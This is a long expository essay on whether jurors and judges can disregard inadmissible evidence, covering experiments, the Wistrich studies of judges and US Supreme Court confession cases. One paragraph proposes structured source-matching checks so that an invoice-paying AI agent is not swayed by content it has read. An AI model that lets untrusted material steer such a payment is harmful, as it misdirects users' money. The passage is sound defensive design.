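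That is a weak basis for choosing the full package. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, and if none of the additions had any effect, fifteen independent tests would produce at least one result below the usual 5% threshold more than half the time. In the usual version of the coding method the researchers used, the interaction also compares the groups that received zero, two or four additions with those that received one or three, so it does not directly compare all four additions with none.

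Study 2 compared four groups directly, with 624 new participants and the same case:

| Group | Convicted |
|---|---|
| No inadmissible evidence | 70 of 161 (43.5%) |
| Evidence, no objection | 68 of 152 (44.7%) |
| Evidence and an instruction to disregard it | 72 of 155 (46.5%) |
| Evidence, instruction and all four additions | 58 of 156 (37.2%) |

The four groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.371). Neither hearing about the conviction (p = 0.823) nor the plain instruction (p = 0.763) had a detectable effect. The package did significantly better than the plain instruction on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, but not on the standard two-tailed test (p = 0.098). The researchers had registered their prediction in advance, which is the usual justification for a one-tailed test.

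The conviction rate was 46.5% among people who received the plain instruction and 37.2% in the comparison group, a ratio of 1.25. Sandberg and colleagues write that the first group was 1.47 times more likely to convict, but 1.47 is the ratio of the odds, not of the conviction rates.

Exposure raised convictions by only about one point, so an instruction had almost nothing to undo, and a figure for residual influence would be meaningless. Sandberg and colleagues still count the study as further evidence that instructions fail, but they acknowledge that the lack of an exposure effect could explain the result.

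If the package worked at all, it may have done so by making jurors more lenient in general rather than by helping them disregard the old conviction. Jurors who received it convicted less often than people who had never heard of the old conviction, and it included an argument that the prosecution's case was weak. A fifth group that received such an argument without the inadmissible evidence would have helped to separate the two explanations. Participants also spent only about eight minutes on the study, did not deliberate, and were given no attention checks.

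### Why a juror might fail

Psychologists have four main explanations for why jurors are still influenced by information they were told to disregard. The first is that trying to suppress a thought makes it more prominent. Tolstoy recalled a childhood game in which he had to stand in a corner and not think of a white bear, and he could not do it. According to Daniel Wegner's 1994 theory of ironic processes, the effect is strongest when the mind is busy with something else. Sandberg and colleagues note that jurors are in that position because they must follow complex evidence while remembering long instructions.

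Sklansky replies that this confuses forgetting a fact with not using it. Judges usually ask jurors only to leave a fact out of their reasoning, and people regularly do that when they apply rules under which only some facts count. If they couldn't, the problem would affect law in general, not just juries.

A second explanation, reactance, is that people resist when someone restricts their freedom. A juror who is told not to consider evidence may therefore give it more attention, especially if the order is forceful. Consistent with this, Wolf and Montgomery (1977) reported that jurors ignored inadmissible police testimony only if the judge did not admonish them to ignore it. However, the judge in that study excluded the testimony on the ground that a police stakeout "did not legally extend" to what the officer had seen of the defendant. Jurors may have rebelled because the restriction made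 no sense.

Both explanations predict that an instruction can backfire, leaving jurors more influenced than if the judge had said nothing. That happened in the Chicago insurance experiment, but in the wiretap experiment all four safeguards reduced the influence on jurors. Backfiring is therefore possible but not normal.

The third explanation is that jurors turn evidence into a story. In the model developed by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors combine the evidence with their knowledge of the world to form an account of what happened, learn the legal definitions from the judge, and then match the account to a definition. The story also affects how jurors interpret the rest of the evidence. For example, a juror who hears an inadmissible remark that the defendant was jealous may then understand an ambiguous text message as a threat. The juror may still read the message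 that way after setting the remark aside, because disregarding the remark does not automatically reverse the interpretations it produced.

Sklansky accepts most of this model but not the conclusion that instructions must fail. Jurors revise their stories throughout a trial as new evidence arrives, so they may also be able to revise them when the judge tells them to disregard something. They can also decide which items to consider before judging the evidence as a whole, just as they leave out what they dreamed the night before. These arguments show that jurors can comply, but not how often they do. A juror who has forgotten why the text message seemed threatening has no obvious reason to reconsider that impression.

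The last explanation is that jurors understand the order but choose to put a correct verdict first. This best explains why they treat unreliable and illegally obtained recordings differently, since only the illegally obtained ones are likely to help them reach the right verdict. In *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981) showed videotapes of a simulated murder trial to 288 mock jurors. Inadmissible evidence for conviction did not change their verdicts, but inadmissible evidence for acquittal did. This also fits the explanation, because people who would hate to convict an innocent person have a strong reason to use forbidden evidence of innocence.

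A related result comes from lawsuits against the police over illegal searches. What the officers found should not affect whether they had the right to look. Jonathan Casper, a political scientist at Northwestern University, found that jurors awarded punitive damages in 52% of cases when the search had turned up wrongdoing, and in more than 65% when it had found nothing or they did not know the outcome, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The difference persisted when a judge ordered jurors to disregard the outcome. Some may have thought that a person caught with contraband deserved less money. Others may have shown hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once one knows it, and so overestimated the officers' grounds for the search.

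These explanations call for different remedies. A better reason to disregard the barred evidence might persuade a juror who is unwilling to do so, but it would do little for one who no longer knows which beliefs came from that evidence. Most of the experiments measure only verdicts, so their results don't show whether jurors were unwilling or unable to disregard it.

### Sklansky's objections to the experiments

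Sklansky collected 33 published experiments on evidentiary instructions and found no consistent pattern. The instruction worked in some, failed in others and backfired in a few. The result could depend on the seriousness of the charge, the jurors' personalities or the wording of the instruction. Hardly any specific finding had been replicated. Lloyd-Bostock (2000) studied the same question as Wissler and Saks and also found that jurors misused prior convictions, but the detailed results did not match.

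Many of the experiments also lacked an exposed group, meaning jurors who heard the evidence and were not told to disregard it. Several compared instructed jurors only with clean jurors, who had never heard the evidence. This comparison cannot show how much of the evidence's effect the instruction removed. Suppose 50% of clean jurors convict and 60% of instructed jurors do. If 62% would have convicted without the instruction, it removed very little of the effect, and residual influence is 83%. If 90% would have convicted, the instruction removed most of the effect, and residual influence is 25%.

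Most experiments also left out deliberation. Real jurors have to defend their reasoning to each other, and mock jurors who deliberate sometimes remind one another to ignore inadmissible evidence. Kerwin and Shaffer (1994) found that an instruction to disregard police testimony appeared wholly effective among jurors who deliberated and only partly effective among those who did not. But deliberation may have limited power to change a verdict. Broeder reports that the Chicago researchers interviewed jurors from 213 criminal trials and found that when the first ballot was divided, the majority on that ballot won about 90% of the time. If inadmissible evidence has already produced a majority for conviction, deliberation will often fail to reverse it.

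Some of the instructions were too weak to test whether jurors can disregard evidence. Greene and Dodge (1995) told mock jurors in a bank robbery case to use the defendant's criminal record only to help determine the robber's identity. A juror could follow this instruction and still reason that someone who had committed one crime had probably committed this one too. In other experiments, researchers asked jurors whether they believed the defendant was guilty instead of how they would vote. Kerwin and Shaffer found that an instruction could change the verdicts of deliberating jurors without changing their beliefs. The law requires only the change in verdict, since a juror may think a defendant is guilty and still acquit because the admissible evidence is insufficient.

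Sklansky's fourth objection is that researchers sometimes found no significant difference between instructed and uninstructed jurors and concluded that the instruction had no effect, when the experiment may have been too small to detect one. The newer studies are open to the same mistake. In the bar-shooting case, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of hearing about the old conviction runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 12. The instruction's effect is equally uncertain, so the study does not show that either effect is zero.

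Publication bias may have distorted the record further. Journals prefer positive results, which in this field usually meant evidence that jurors are biased. Many of the psychologists also expected instructions to fail and saw themselves as correcting the law's naive assumptions. Sklansky infers that studies in which instructions worked were less likely to be published. This is plausible, but Sklansky offers no count of unpublished studies to support it. Steblay and colleagues, who included some unpublished results, calculated how many undiscovered studies with null results it would take to cancel their findings. The numbers were large enough to suggest that the effects were real, though perhaps smaller than they seemed.

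Together, these objections refute the claim that instructions never work, but they do not show that jurors follow instructions, as courts presume. Sklansky does not defend that presumption either, and argues that an instruction can be good enough if the errors it leaves are small compared with the other imperfections of a jury trial. Two of the four main criticisms do not apply to the wiretap experiment, which had all three conditions and gave clear instructions, and it still found that a substantial part of the effect remained. However, its participants did not deliberate, and its clean and instructed groups were recruited in separate waves. The older experiments with weak instructions are also somewhat relevant to real trials because, as Sklansky concedes, real judges sometimes give incoherent instructions too.

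### Why there is no failure rate per juror

The experiments compare groups. Each person hears one version of the trial and gives one verdict, so nobody observes how the same person would have voted after hearing another version. A residual influence of 70% therefore does not show that 70% of jurors disobeyed.

In the group that heard the wiretap and a plain order to disregard it, 82% convicted. About 56% of people convict in this case without hearing the recording, so many of the guilty votes in the instructed group probably came from people who would have convicted anyway. Some of these jurors may have followed the order perfectly and others may have ignored it, but their verdicts look the same. The experiment can therefore show only how the groups differed. Per 100 people, the instructed group had about 26 more convictions than the clean condition and about 12 fewer than the exposed one.

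Even these figures are net. If some jurors overcorrected and acquitted a defendant they would have convicted on the admissible evidence alone, they would offset an equal number whom the recording had pushed towards conviction. A group could therefore convict at the same rate as jurors who never heard the recording, even if many of its members had erred.

A verdict also conceals partial compliance. Suppose a juror convicts whenever the probability of guilt seems higher than 80%. The admissible evidence puts it at 60%, the wiretap raises it to 95%, and the judge's order lowers it to 85%. The order has removed more than a quarter of the recording's effect on the juror's belief, but the juror still convicts. If the threshold had been 90%, the same change in belief would have turned a conviction into an acquittal. Experimenters usually choose evenly balanced cases, in which many people are close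 to their threshold, so the shifts in verdicts they observe may be larger than the same evidence would cause in a one-sided case.

The figure also depends on the scale of measurement. In percentage points, about 70% of the wiretap's effect remained after the plain order. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds instead, which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, about 50% of the effect remained. Both figures are valid, but a reader comparing residual influence across two experiments needs to know that both used the same scale.

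Researchers could better estimate the effects on individual jurors by asking each one for a verdict before the barred evidence, after it, and after the instruction to disregard it. But a juror who has just committed to a verdict may be reluctant to change it, and the repeated questions would reveal the experiment's purpose.

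## Whether trained judges do better

In trials without a jury, judges have to disregard evidence they have excluded. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1981 that judges "routinely hear inadmissible evidence that they are presumed to ignore". Their training and experience may help them ignore it. But they also see more inadmissible material than jurors do, usually decide alone, and may be too confident in their self-control to avoid seeing the material.

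### The same case for judges and laypeople

Landsman and Rakos (1994), in *A preliminary inquiry into the effect of potentially biasing information on judges*, gave judges and adults eligible for jury service the same invented lawsuit over a defective product. The inadmissible fact was that the defendant had taken steps after the injury to prevent another. Courts don't allow this as proof of fault, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make their products safer. Some participants never learned the fact, some learned it without a warning, and some learned it along with a ruling that excluded it.

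The fact hurt the defendant's case about equally with both groups. According to Vidmar (2011), in *The Psychology of Trial Judging*, the instruction to disregard it had no effect on either group. The evidence comes from one case and one type of barred fact. Wistrich and colleagues suspect that the design exaggerated the effect, because the judges had to follow another judge's ruling, which may have provoked reactance.

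Real trials offer an indirect comparison. Vidmar reports that judges and juries agree on the proper verdict in about 80% of cases. In the criminal cases where they disagree, the judge is more inclined to convict. One likely reason is that the judge often knows of a criminal record the jury never heard about, although judges may also have a different idea of reasonable doubt.

### What 265 judges did

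Wistrich and colleagues recruited 265 judges at five training conferences. They included state trial judges from Maricopa County in Arizona and from an unnamed large city, federal district judges, and federal magistrate judges, who mostly handle the stages before trial. The groups averaged between 7 and 14 years on the bench. Each judge anonymously decided several short cases. For each case, some judges read a version with the barred information and others read one without it.

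In most cases, the judges who saw the information began by ruling on whether it was admissible. The last column below covers only judges who excluded it or had no choice about whether to admit it. Numbers in brackets after an average show how many judges it covers.

| Barred information | Decision | Never saw it | Saw it and had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Average award | $808,000 (37) | $2,210,000 (38) |
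| Settlement offer of $175,000 | Average award | $1,396,000 (47) | $612,000 (53) |
| Plaintiff's talk with a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 25 of 45 (56%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted | 27 of 55 (49%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average award | $778,000 (43) | $685,000 (61) |
| Facts the government had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months (12) | 85.9 months (13) |
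| What a police search had found | Upheld the grounds for the search | 11 of 46 (24%) | 13 of 47 (28%) |
| Confession after a request for a lawyer | Convicted | 9 of 51 (18%) | 11 of 53 (21%) |

The settlement figures come from the case of a 31-year-old teacher who lost his right arm when a delivery truck hit him. The judge had tried to help the parties settle before trial, and the teacher's lawyer had demanded a sum during those talks. The materials reminded the judges that the talks were inadmissible. Even so, the high demand nearly tripled the average award, and the low one cut it by more than half. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number when estimating an uncertain amount.

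A few very large awards pull up the averages, which therefore exaggerate the change in a typical award. The median award rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high demand and fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low one. The two groups that heard no figure also had very different averages, although they read almost the same case. The direction of both effects is still secure, because a test that uses only the ranking of the awards confirmed them (p < 0.001 for the high demand and p < 0.005 for the low one). *Inside the Judicial Mind*, an earlier paper by the same team (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich), had already found anchoring in judges. In its experiment, some judges first had to decide whether a claim exceeded the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. Most ruled that it did, and then awarded less than judges who had not considered the question.

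In the privilege case, a consultant claimed that, over breakfast, the owner of a film studio had promised him a producer credit. The owner was too ill to testify, and the consultant's only support was a waitress who thought she had heard the promise. The evidence at issue was a recording in which the consultant admitted to a lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Of the judges who ruled the recording privileged, 29.2% found for the consultant, compared with 55.6% of those who never knew of it. Another 12 judges ordered him to hand it over, and 25% of them found for him, so excluding the recording made little visible difference. Some judges wrote that they would withdraw from such a case.

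The sexual history case concerned an alleged rape at a student party. The defendant said the woman had consented, and witnesses were ready to testify that she often had casual sex after drinking. Judges who excluded this testimony convicted less than half as often as judges who never saw it. In an earlier version of the case, only 4 of the 33 judges who did not see the testimony convicted. The testimony could hardly lower a rate that was already so low, so the researchers rewrote the case with stronger evidence of guilt.

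Comparing only the judges who excluded the evidence could be misleading, because they may have been less inclined to convict from the start, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the 48 judges who saw the sexual history had convicted at the same rate as the judges who did not see it, about 24 would have convicted. The 35 who excluded it produced 7 convictions, so even if the other 13 had all convicted, the total would have been only 20. The same calculation holds for the privileged recording, but by a narrow margin.

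The effect of the old convictions is the weakest of the five. The plaintiff was a mechanic who lost the use of an arm when a machine with a faulty safety switch tipped over on him, and his last conviction for swindling elderly people was 14 years old. Judges who excluded the convictions awarded 12% less on average, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.075).

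In the sentencing case, a man convicted of possessing methamphetamine had cooperated with prosecutors, who promised not to use what he told them against him. He then revealed that he had helped to make the drug and that a 15-year-old girl had tested it. Prosecutors broke the promise and asked for a longer sentence. Thirteen of 15 judges refused the request, but only 6 of those 13 chose the minimum of 78 months. In the comparison group, every judge chose the minimum except one, who went below the permitted range and whom the researchers excluded.

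The only exposed group in these cases was the few judges who chose to admit the information, so the experiments cannot quantify residual influence.

### Why making the ruling was not enough

A judge who excludes a recording knows the rule, accepts it and has just applied it, but this did not reliably remove the recording's influence. The recording may already have changed the judge's view of the other evidence, just as it may have changed a juror's story of the case. For example, a judge who has heard the consultant's admission has reason to think that the waitress misheard.

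Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Golding and Hauselt (1994) that measured how much such impressions persist. Students rated a teaching assistant's niceness out of ten. Those who had heard nothing bad about her gave her 9.33 on average, and those who had heard an unflattering story gave her 6.58. When the storyteller added that the story should have stayed private, the rating was 6.71, so about 95% of the story's effect remained. When the storyteller said that the story was about somebody else, the rating rose to 8.09, but about 45% of the effect remained even though the students no longer had any reason to believe it of her.

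Judges might instead have used the barred evidence on purpose, to reach the result they thought just. Wistrich and colleagues find this implausible, above all in the settlement case, where they see no idea of justice that would lead a judge to award more after a high demand and less after a low one. Their argument is less decisive than it looks, because a plaintiff who would accept $175,000 has revealed something about how he values his loss, as they acknowledge, and a judge could deliberately take that into account. As with the jurors, decisions alone can't show whether the judges were unwilling or unable to disregard the evidence.

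The researchers also found no sign, in the cases where they checked, that longer-serving judges resisted the barred information better, although the groups were so small that they could have missed a modest advantage.

Vidmar warns that short written cases may inflate such effects, because a judge in a real trial weighs the barred item among many others and hears lawyers argue about them. Real stakes could weaken or strengthen the effects. A judge has more reason to obey the rules when someone's money or liberty depends on the decision, but also more reason to stop a claim the judge knows to be false.

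Wistrich and colleagues recommend that a judge who runs settlement talks or reviews disputed documents not decide the case. They also prefer firm rules of admissibility to balancing tests, because balancing encourages lawyers to show the judge evidence that may turn out to be barred.

### The search and the confession

In the search case, a police officer thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine coming from a parked car. Some judges decided whether to issue a warrant to search the trunk. Others learned that the officer had already searched it and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that evening, and they decided whether the evidence was admissible. Both groups had to decide whether the officer had probable cause based only on what he knew before the search. About a quarter of each group found that he did.

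A man suspected of robbing a shop asked for a lawyer twice, but the police kept questioning him, and he eventually confessed, describing details that they had not told him. All but one of the 54 judges excluded the confession, and they convicted about as often as judges who had never heard of it. Mock jurors did much worse with illegally obtained evidence in Kassin and Sommers's wiretap experiment. Without the recording, 24% convicted, compared with 79% when it was admitted and 55% when the judge excluded it as illegally obtained, so more than half of its effect remained after exclusion. The two cases are too different for an exact comparison, but they suggest that judges may be better than jurors at disregarding illegally obtained evidence.

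Neither result rules out a moderate influence. The 95% confidence interval for the confession's effect on convictions runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 18, and the interval for the search is wider. Effects as large as the 29-point drop in the sexual history case are unlikely. The search result also has strong support from three later experiments with 900 state and federal judges, reported in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011). The judges again ruled similarly whether or not they knew what a search had uncovered.

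Both bars protect constitutional rights, but Wistrich and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference, because they see no reason why judges would take attorney-client privilege less seriously. They suggest tentatively that judges are more careful when a higher court is likely to check the decision. Defendants often appeal against convictions and rulings on searches, whereas higher courts rarely change an award for pain or a sentence within the permitted range, and prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal. This explanation fits all the cases, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. The judges were also answering an anonymous questionnaire that no court would review, so they would have had to carry the habit over from their work.

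Another possibility is that judges are reluctant to use barred evidence to convict but willing to use it to acquit, like the mock jurors who were swayed only by inadmissible evidence of innocence. The sexual history case fits this pattern. The sentencing case fits less well, since judges there used barred information against a defendant, although his guilt was no longer in question. Judges may also have believed the confession and compensated by demanding stronger proof from the remaining evidence, which would mean the confession did affect their reasoning.

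### What a structured test changes

In their 2011 experiments, Rachlinski and colleagues found that judges who knew the outcome of a search misjudged how likely it had been to succeed. But this knowledge, which the judges were barred from using, did not change their legal rulings.

This could happen if judges decide probable cause without estimating probabilities. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may rely on rules of thumb for common situations, such as the rule that an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs is not enough. A judge can apply that rule by checking what the officer reported, without considering what was in the trunk.

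In negligence cases, by contrast, a judge has to decide how foreseeable the harm was, so hindsight bias in that estimate directly affects the verdict. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which knowing the outcome biased judges in a criminal case. Awards for pain are even more vulnerable to bias, since the judge must turn a general impression into a sum of money without fixed steps to follow.

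The evidence for structured tests is only suggestive, because none of these experiments had judges decide the same question with and without such a test. Structure also doesn't easily explain the confession case, in which judges had to weigh all the evidence of guilt. And a rule of thumb can make decisions consistent without making them correct.

In the sentencing case, the permitted range limited the effect of the barred information. Most judges refused to raise the range, so the information could add at most 19 months to the 78-month minimum. Had they granted the request, the new minimum would have been 151 months. Wistrich and colleagues propose similar guidelines for damages, which would limit the influence of a stray number and give judges a better starting point.

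A structured test for the agent paying an invoice might require the recipient's account to match the one in the user's request, and the amount to match the invoice and stay below a fixed limit. Each condition refers to a named source, so the agent can check it without forming an overall impression of the payment. A condition such as "the account appears legitimate" doesn't specify a source, so anything the agent has read could affect the answer.

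## When courts use something stronger than an instruction

American courts presume that jurors follow a judge's instructions about evidence, although experiments suggest that jurors often follow them only in part. But since 1964, the US Supreme Court has held that an instruction is not enough for certain confessions. In those cases, the trial court has to edit the confession, keep it from the jury or hold a separate trial. The justices often disagreed about when such a safeguard is worth its drawbacks.

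### A presumption that many judges doubted

In *Opper v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court wrote that the American theory of trial "relies upon the ability of a jury to follow instructions". Justice Jackson had called that idea a fiction five years earlier, and Sklansky quotes similar criticism from other judges. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, described the limiting instruction as a "mental gymnastic" beyond the powers of jurors or anybody else. Jerome Frank, who sat on the same court, compared evidentiary instructions to the words of an exorcism, which people keep reciting after they stop believing in evil spirits.

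The best-known modern defence of the presumption that jurors follow instructions is *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), in which Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court majority that the presumption is "pragmatic". He didn't claim that it is always true. He wrote that it rests mainly on the belief that relying on instructions is a reasonable compromise between the interests of the state and those of the defendant. If so, the compromise may be reasonable for only some kinds of evidence.

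### A confession that jurors had to judge for themselves

The first major exception concerned confessions that the police may have forced. In *Jackson v. Denno*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1964, a man convicted of murder in New York said the police had questioned him while he was in pain from bullet wounds and had refused him water until he answered. The police denied it. In New York, the same jury decided both whether the confession was voluntary and whether the defendant was guilty. If the jurors found the confession involuntary, they had to ignore it.

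The Court worried that jurors who believed the confession would be under pressure to call it voluntary, because otherwise a guilty man might go free. It also worried that jurors who found the confession involuntary might still use it, perhaps unconsciously, to settle their doubts about the other evidence. Nobody could check whether either had happened, because the jury announced only whether the defendant was guilty.

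The Constitution bars coerced confessions even when they are true, partly to make the police obey the law. The Court thought jurors might find this policy hard to understand, so it required someone other than the convicting jury, such as the trial judge or a second jury, to decide first whether a confession was voluntary. The new safeguard added fairly little work, because a judge can hold a hearing without repeating the trial. The Court ordered a new trial for Jackson only if a hearing showed that his confession was involuntary.

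### An accusation by the other defendant

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bruton v. United States* (1968), prosecutors had tried George Bruton and William Evans together for an armed postal robbery. Evans had told a postal inspector that he and Bruton committed it. Evans didn't testify, so Bruton's lawyer could not cross-examine him. The trial judge told the jury to use the confession against Evans but not against Bruton.

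The Court had approved this kind of instruction in 1957 but now reversed itself. To obey, jurors had to accept that Evans committed the robbery with Bruton, then disregard that when judging Bruton. Evans's accusation was also suspect because accomplices have a motive to shift blame. The Court concluded that the instruction could not replace Bruton's constitutional right to cross-examine witnesses against him. It acknowledged that nobody could know whether the jurors had obeyed, but it considered the risk too great. It also cited the Chicago insurance experiment to suggest that an instruction can make evidence harder to disregard.

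Hand had defended limiting instructions because he thought they let juries hear useful evidence that the formal rules would otherwise exclude, and so "probably" helped the search for truth. On that view, it hardly matters if jurors disobey. The Court replied that prosecutors had other ways to use a confession against the person who made it. Hand's argument is weaker still when a rule protects something other than accuracy, such as a promise of confidentiality, because any forbidden use then defeats the rule's purpose.

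Justice Byron White dissented. He agreed that jurors might be unable to ignore a defendant's own coerced confession, which can be excellent evidence. But he thought jurors could understand that an accomplice's accusation is unreliable and disregard it. The mock-juror experiments give White some support, since people seem to disregard evidence more readily when they have a reason to doubt it. Justice Potter Stewart, who agreed with the majority, thought some accusations were both suspect and "difficult to discount". Jurors may find an accusation like Evans's convincing because he also admitted his own guilt.

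In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruz v. New York* (1987), the defendant had also confessed. According to a witness, Eulogio Cruz had described how he and his brother Benjamin tried to rob a petrol station and Benjamin killed the attendant. Benjamin gave a similar account on video. In an earlier case, a plurality of the Court (the largest group of justices, but not a majority) had reasoned that a second confession does little extra damage when the jury has already heard the defendant's own. The Court rejected this reasoning by five votes to four and applied the ban to matching confessions too. A matching account can do serious harm if the defendant denies having confessed, because it makes the disputed confession more believable.

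### Editing the confession

Prosecutors can sometimes keep a joint trial by redacting one defendant's confession to remove the parts that the jury may not use against the other. In *Richardson*, Clarissa Marsh was on trial with Benjamin Williams for a robbery in which another man, Kareem Martin, shot three people, killing two. Williams's redacted confession left out Marsh entirely. It described a drive to the victims' house during which Martin said he would have to kill them. Marsh later testified that she had been in the back seat but could not hear the conversation over the radio. Her testimony gave the jury a reason to infer that she knew of the plan.

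The Court allowed the edited confession, with an instruction not to use it against Marsh. Scalia argued that an explicit accusation is more vivid than an inference, and that an instruction may keep jurors from drawing the inference at all. He added that a judge can check before trial whether a confession mentions a defendant, but can't predict every connection that later testimony might create.

Justice John Paul Stevens replied that an indirect inference can be more harmful than a direct accusation. The conversation in the car was the only direct evidence that Marsh knew about the planned killings. The prosecutor made the inference easier to draw by reminding jurors of the conversation in his closing speech, after telling them not to use the confession against her. The Court left the consequences of that speech for a lower court to consider.

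Removing only the name can fail in another way. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), a detective read out a confession to a fatal beating and said "deleted" wherever it named Kevin Gray or a third man. When asked who was in the group, the man confessing had supposedly answered, "Me, deleted, deleted, and a few other guys." The Court barred this by five votes to four. A juror wondering whose name was missing could simply look at Gray, the other defendant, and the judge's instruction not to use the confession against him would explain why it had been removed. The gap might even draw attention to the accusation.

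The majority suggested "Me and a few other guys" as a better edit. Scalia, now in dissent, objected that the man had not said this. He thought presenting an altered statement as complete was worse than openly showing the deletion. He added that deleting a name could make a statement senseless. If a suspect is asked who agreed to a beating and replies "Me and Kevin", shortening the reply to "Me" means it no longer describes an agreement.

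### The dispute in *Samia*

In *Samia v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a replacement less conspicuous than "deleted" but still easy to understand. Prosecutors tried Adam Samia, Carl Stillwell and Joseph Hunter for the murder of an estate agent in the Philippines. Stillwell had told investigators that he drove the van in which Samia shot her. He did not testify, but an agent told the jury that Stillwell had described "the other person he was with" pulling the trigger. The judge instructed jurors to use this testimony only against Stillwell.

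The Court upheld Samia's conviction by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the confession did not directly accuse Samia, because it neither named him nor contained an obvious blank. He relied on the presumption that jurors follow instructions and on older cases in which courts had admitted similar confessions. Further editing would also have been unfair to Stillwell, because if the agent had left out the other person, jurors might have thought Stillwell was alone with the victim and shot her himself. The remaining choices were to hold separate trials or exclude the confession, and Thomas considered the drawbacks of both too great.

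Justice Elena Kagan, joined by the other two dissenters, imagined a robbery trial of John and Mary. If John confesses that "Mary and I" robbed someone, prosecutors can't use the confession at their joint trial, even if they replace "Mary" with "deleted". Under the majority's rule, they can use it if they replace "Mary" with "a woman", although Mary is the only woman on trial. In the real case, the prosecutor had opened by telling jurors that Samia shot the victim in a van driven by Stillwell, so they would have recognized "the other person" in the confession at once. Kagan concluded that prosecutors could now always get around *Bruton*.

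The majority treated such confessions as admissible with an instruction unless a narrow exception applied. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected to this default and would have started from the defendant's right to cross-examine the speaker, excluding the confession unless the prosecution could justify an exception. The choice of default matters because nobody can directly observe whether jurors have obeyed the instruction.

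Even Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the result, rejected the majority's use of history. The old cases came mainly from the late nineteenth century and concerned ordinary rules of evidence, not the constitutional right to confront witnesses. Without that history, the decision depends mostly on precedent and the drawbacks of the alternatives. Kagan's account of what the jurors would have understood is more persuasive than the majority's distinction between direct and indirect accusations.

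*Bruton* still applies to explicit accusations. In 2025, Criminal Legal News' *Third Circuit Grants Habeas Relief* reported a successful challenge by a prisoner whose trial judge had read aloud the charges that an alleged accomplice had pleaded guilty to. The appeals court treated the charges and the guilty plea as the accomplice's testimony against the prisoner.

### The remedies and what they cost

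Courts have several alternatives to a plain instruction. The table runs roughly from the weakest safeguard to the strongest.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Jurors hear the evidence, and the judge limits or forbids its use. | It takes almost no time, but some influence may remain. |
| Instruction with reasons | The judge also explains why the law restricts the evidence. | The explanation may draw attention to the evidence or fail to persuade. |
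| Redaction | Jurors hear an edited version. | Editing can distort a statement, and an obvious gap can reveal what is missing. |
| Stipulation | The parties agree on a bare fact, so jurors don't hear the details. | The party with the evidence loses some of its persuasive force. |
| Separate trials or juries | Each jury hears only what it may use against the defendant it is judging. | Witnesses may have to testify again, and juries may reach inconsistent verdicts. |
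| Filter team | People outside the investigation remove privileged documents before investigators read the rest. | Screening needs extra staff, causes delay and can miss documents. |
| Mistrial | The judge stops the trial, and the case can start again with a new jury. | The court loses the work already done. |

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) shows how a stipulation works. After a fight involving a gunshot, prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. They had to prove he had a felony conviction. His was for an assault causing serious injury, and he offered to concede that he had a qualifying conviction if the jury did not learn what it was for. The prosecutors refused, and the trial judge let them present the details.

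The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the judge should have accepted the offer. The charge required proof of a qualifying conviction but not its details, which might tempt jurors to punish Old Chief for the earlier assault. NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, had accused prosecutors of using such details to portray defendants as bad people. The Court did not give defendants a general right to replace evidence with admissions, because prosecutors usually need concrete evidence to tell jurors what happened. But the name of Old Chief's earlier offence was not part of the story of the fight.

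Separate trials keep one defendant's confession from the other's jury, but victims may have to describe a traumatic event twice, and the defendant tried last learns the prosecution's case in advance. White noted that defendants therefore compete over the order of their trials. A court can avoid some of these problems by seating two juries in one courtroom and sending out the other defendant's jury while a witness describes the confession.

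Filter teams keep information from investigators rather than jurors. Suppose agents with a warrant copy a company's entire email server, including its messages to lawyers. A filter team of prosecutors and agents who have no other role in the case reads the messages first, withholds any that appear privileged and passes on the rest. The investigators then have no privileged messages to disregard, unless the team makes a mistake. Defence lawyers may distrust a team that works for the same government as the investigators, so a court can appoint an independent reviewer, called a special master, instead.

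A mistrial is the last resort because it discards everything the first jury heard, including the admissible evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Bruton* that some inadmissible evidence gets into almost every trial, usually by accident. If each mistake required a new jury, few long trials would finish.

### When courts choose a stronger remedy

In *Cruz*, the Court considered how likely jurors were to disregard an instruction and how likely that was to have devastating results. In *Richardson* and *Samia*, it also considered the burden of keeping the evidence separate. An accomplice's explicit accusation is both damaging and hard to set aside, so the Court accepts the burden of redaction or separate trials. Details of a conviction may be less damaging, but a stipulation removes them so easily that the Court required one in *Old Chief*.

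Courts also sometimes rely on instructions for very damaging evidence, partly because stronger measures would be impractical. If the police question a suspect without first giving the required warnings about the right to silence and a lawyer, prosecutors can't use the answers to prove guilt. They may still use them to challenge the defendant's honesty if the defendant testifies. As Thomas pointed out in *Samia*, a defendant's own words are often stronger evidence than an accomplice's accusation. But separate trials wouldn't help here, because the same jury has to decide whether the defendant is honest and whether they are guilty.

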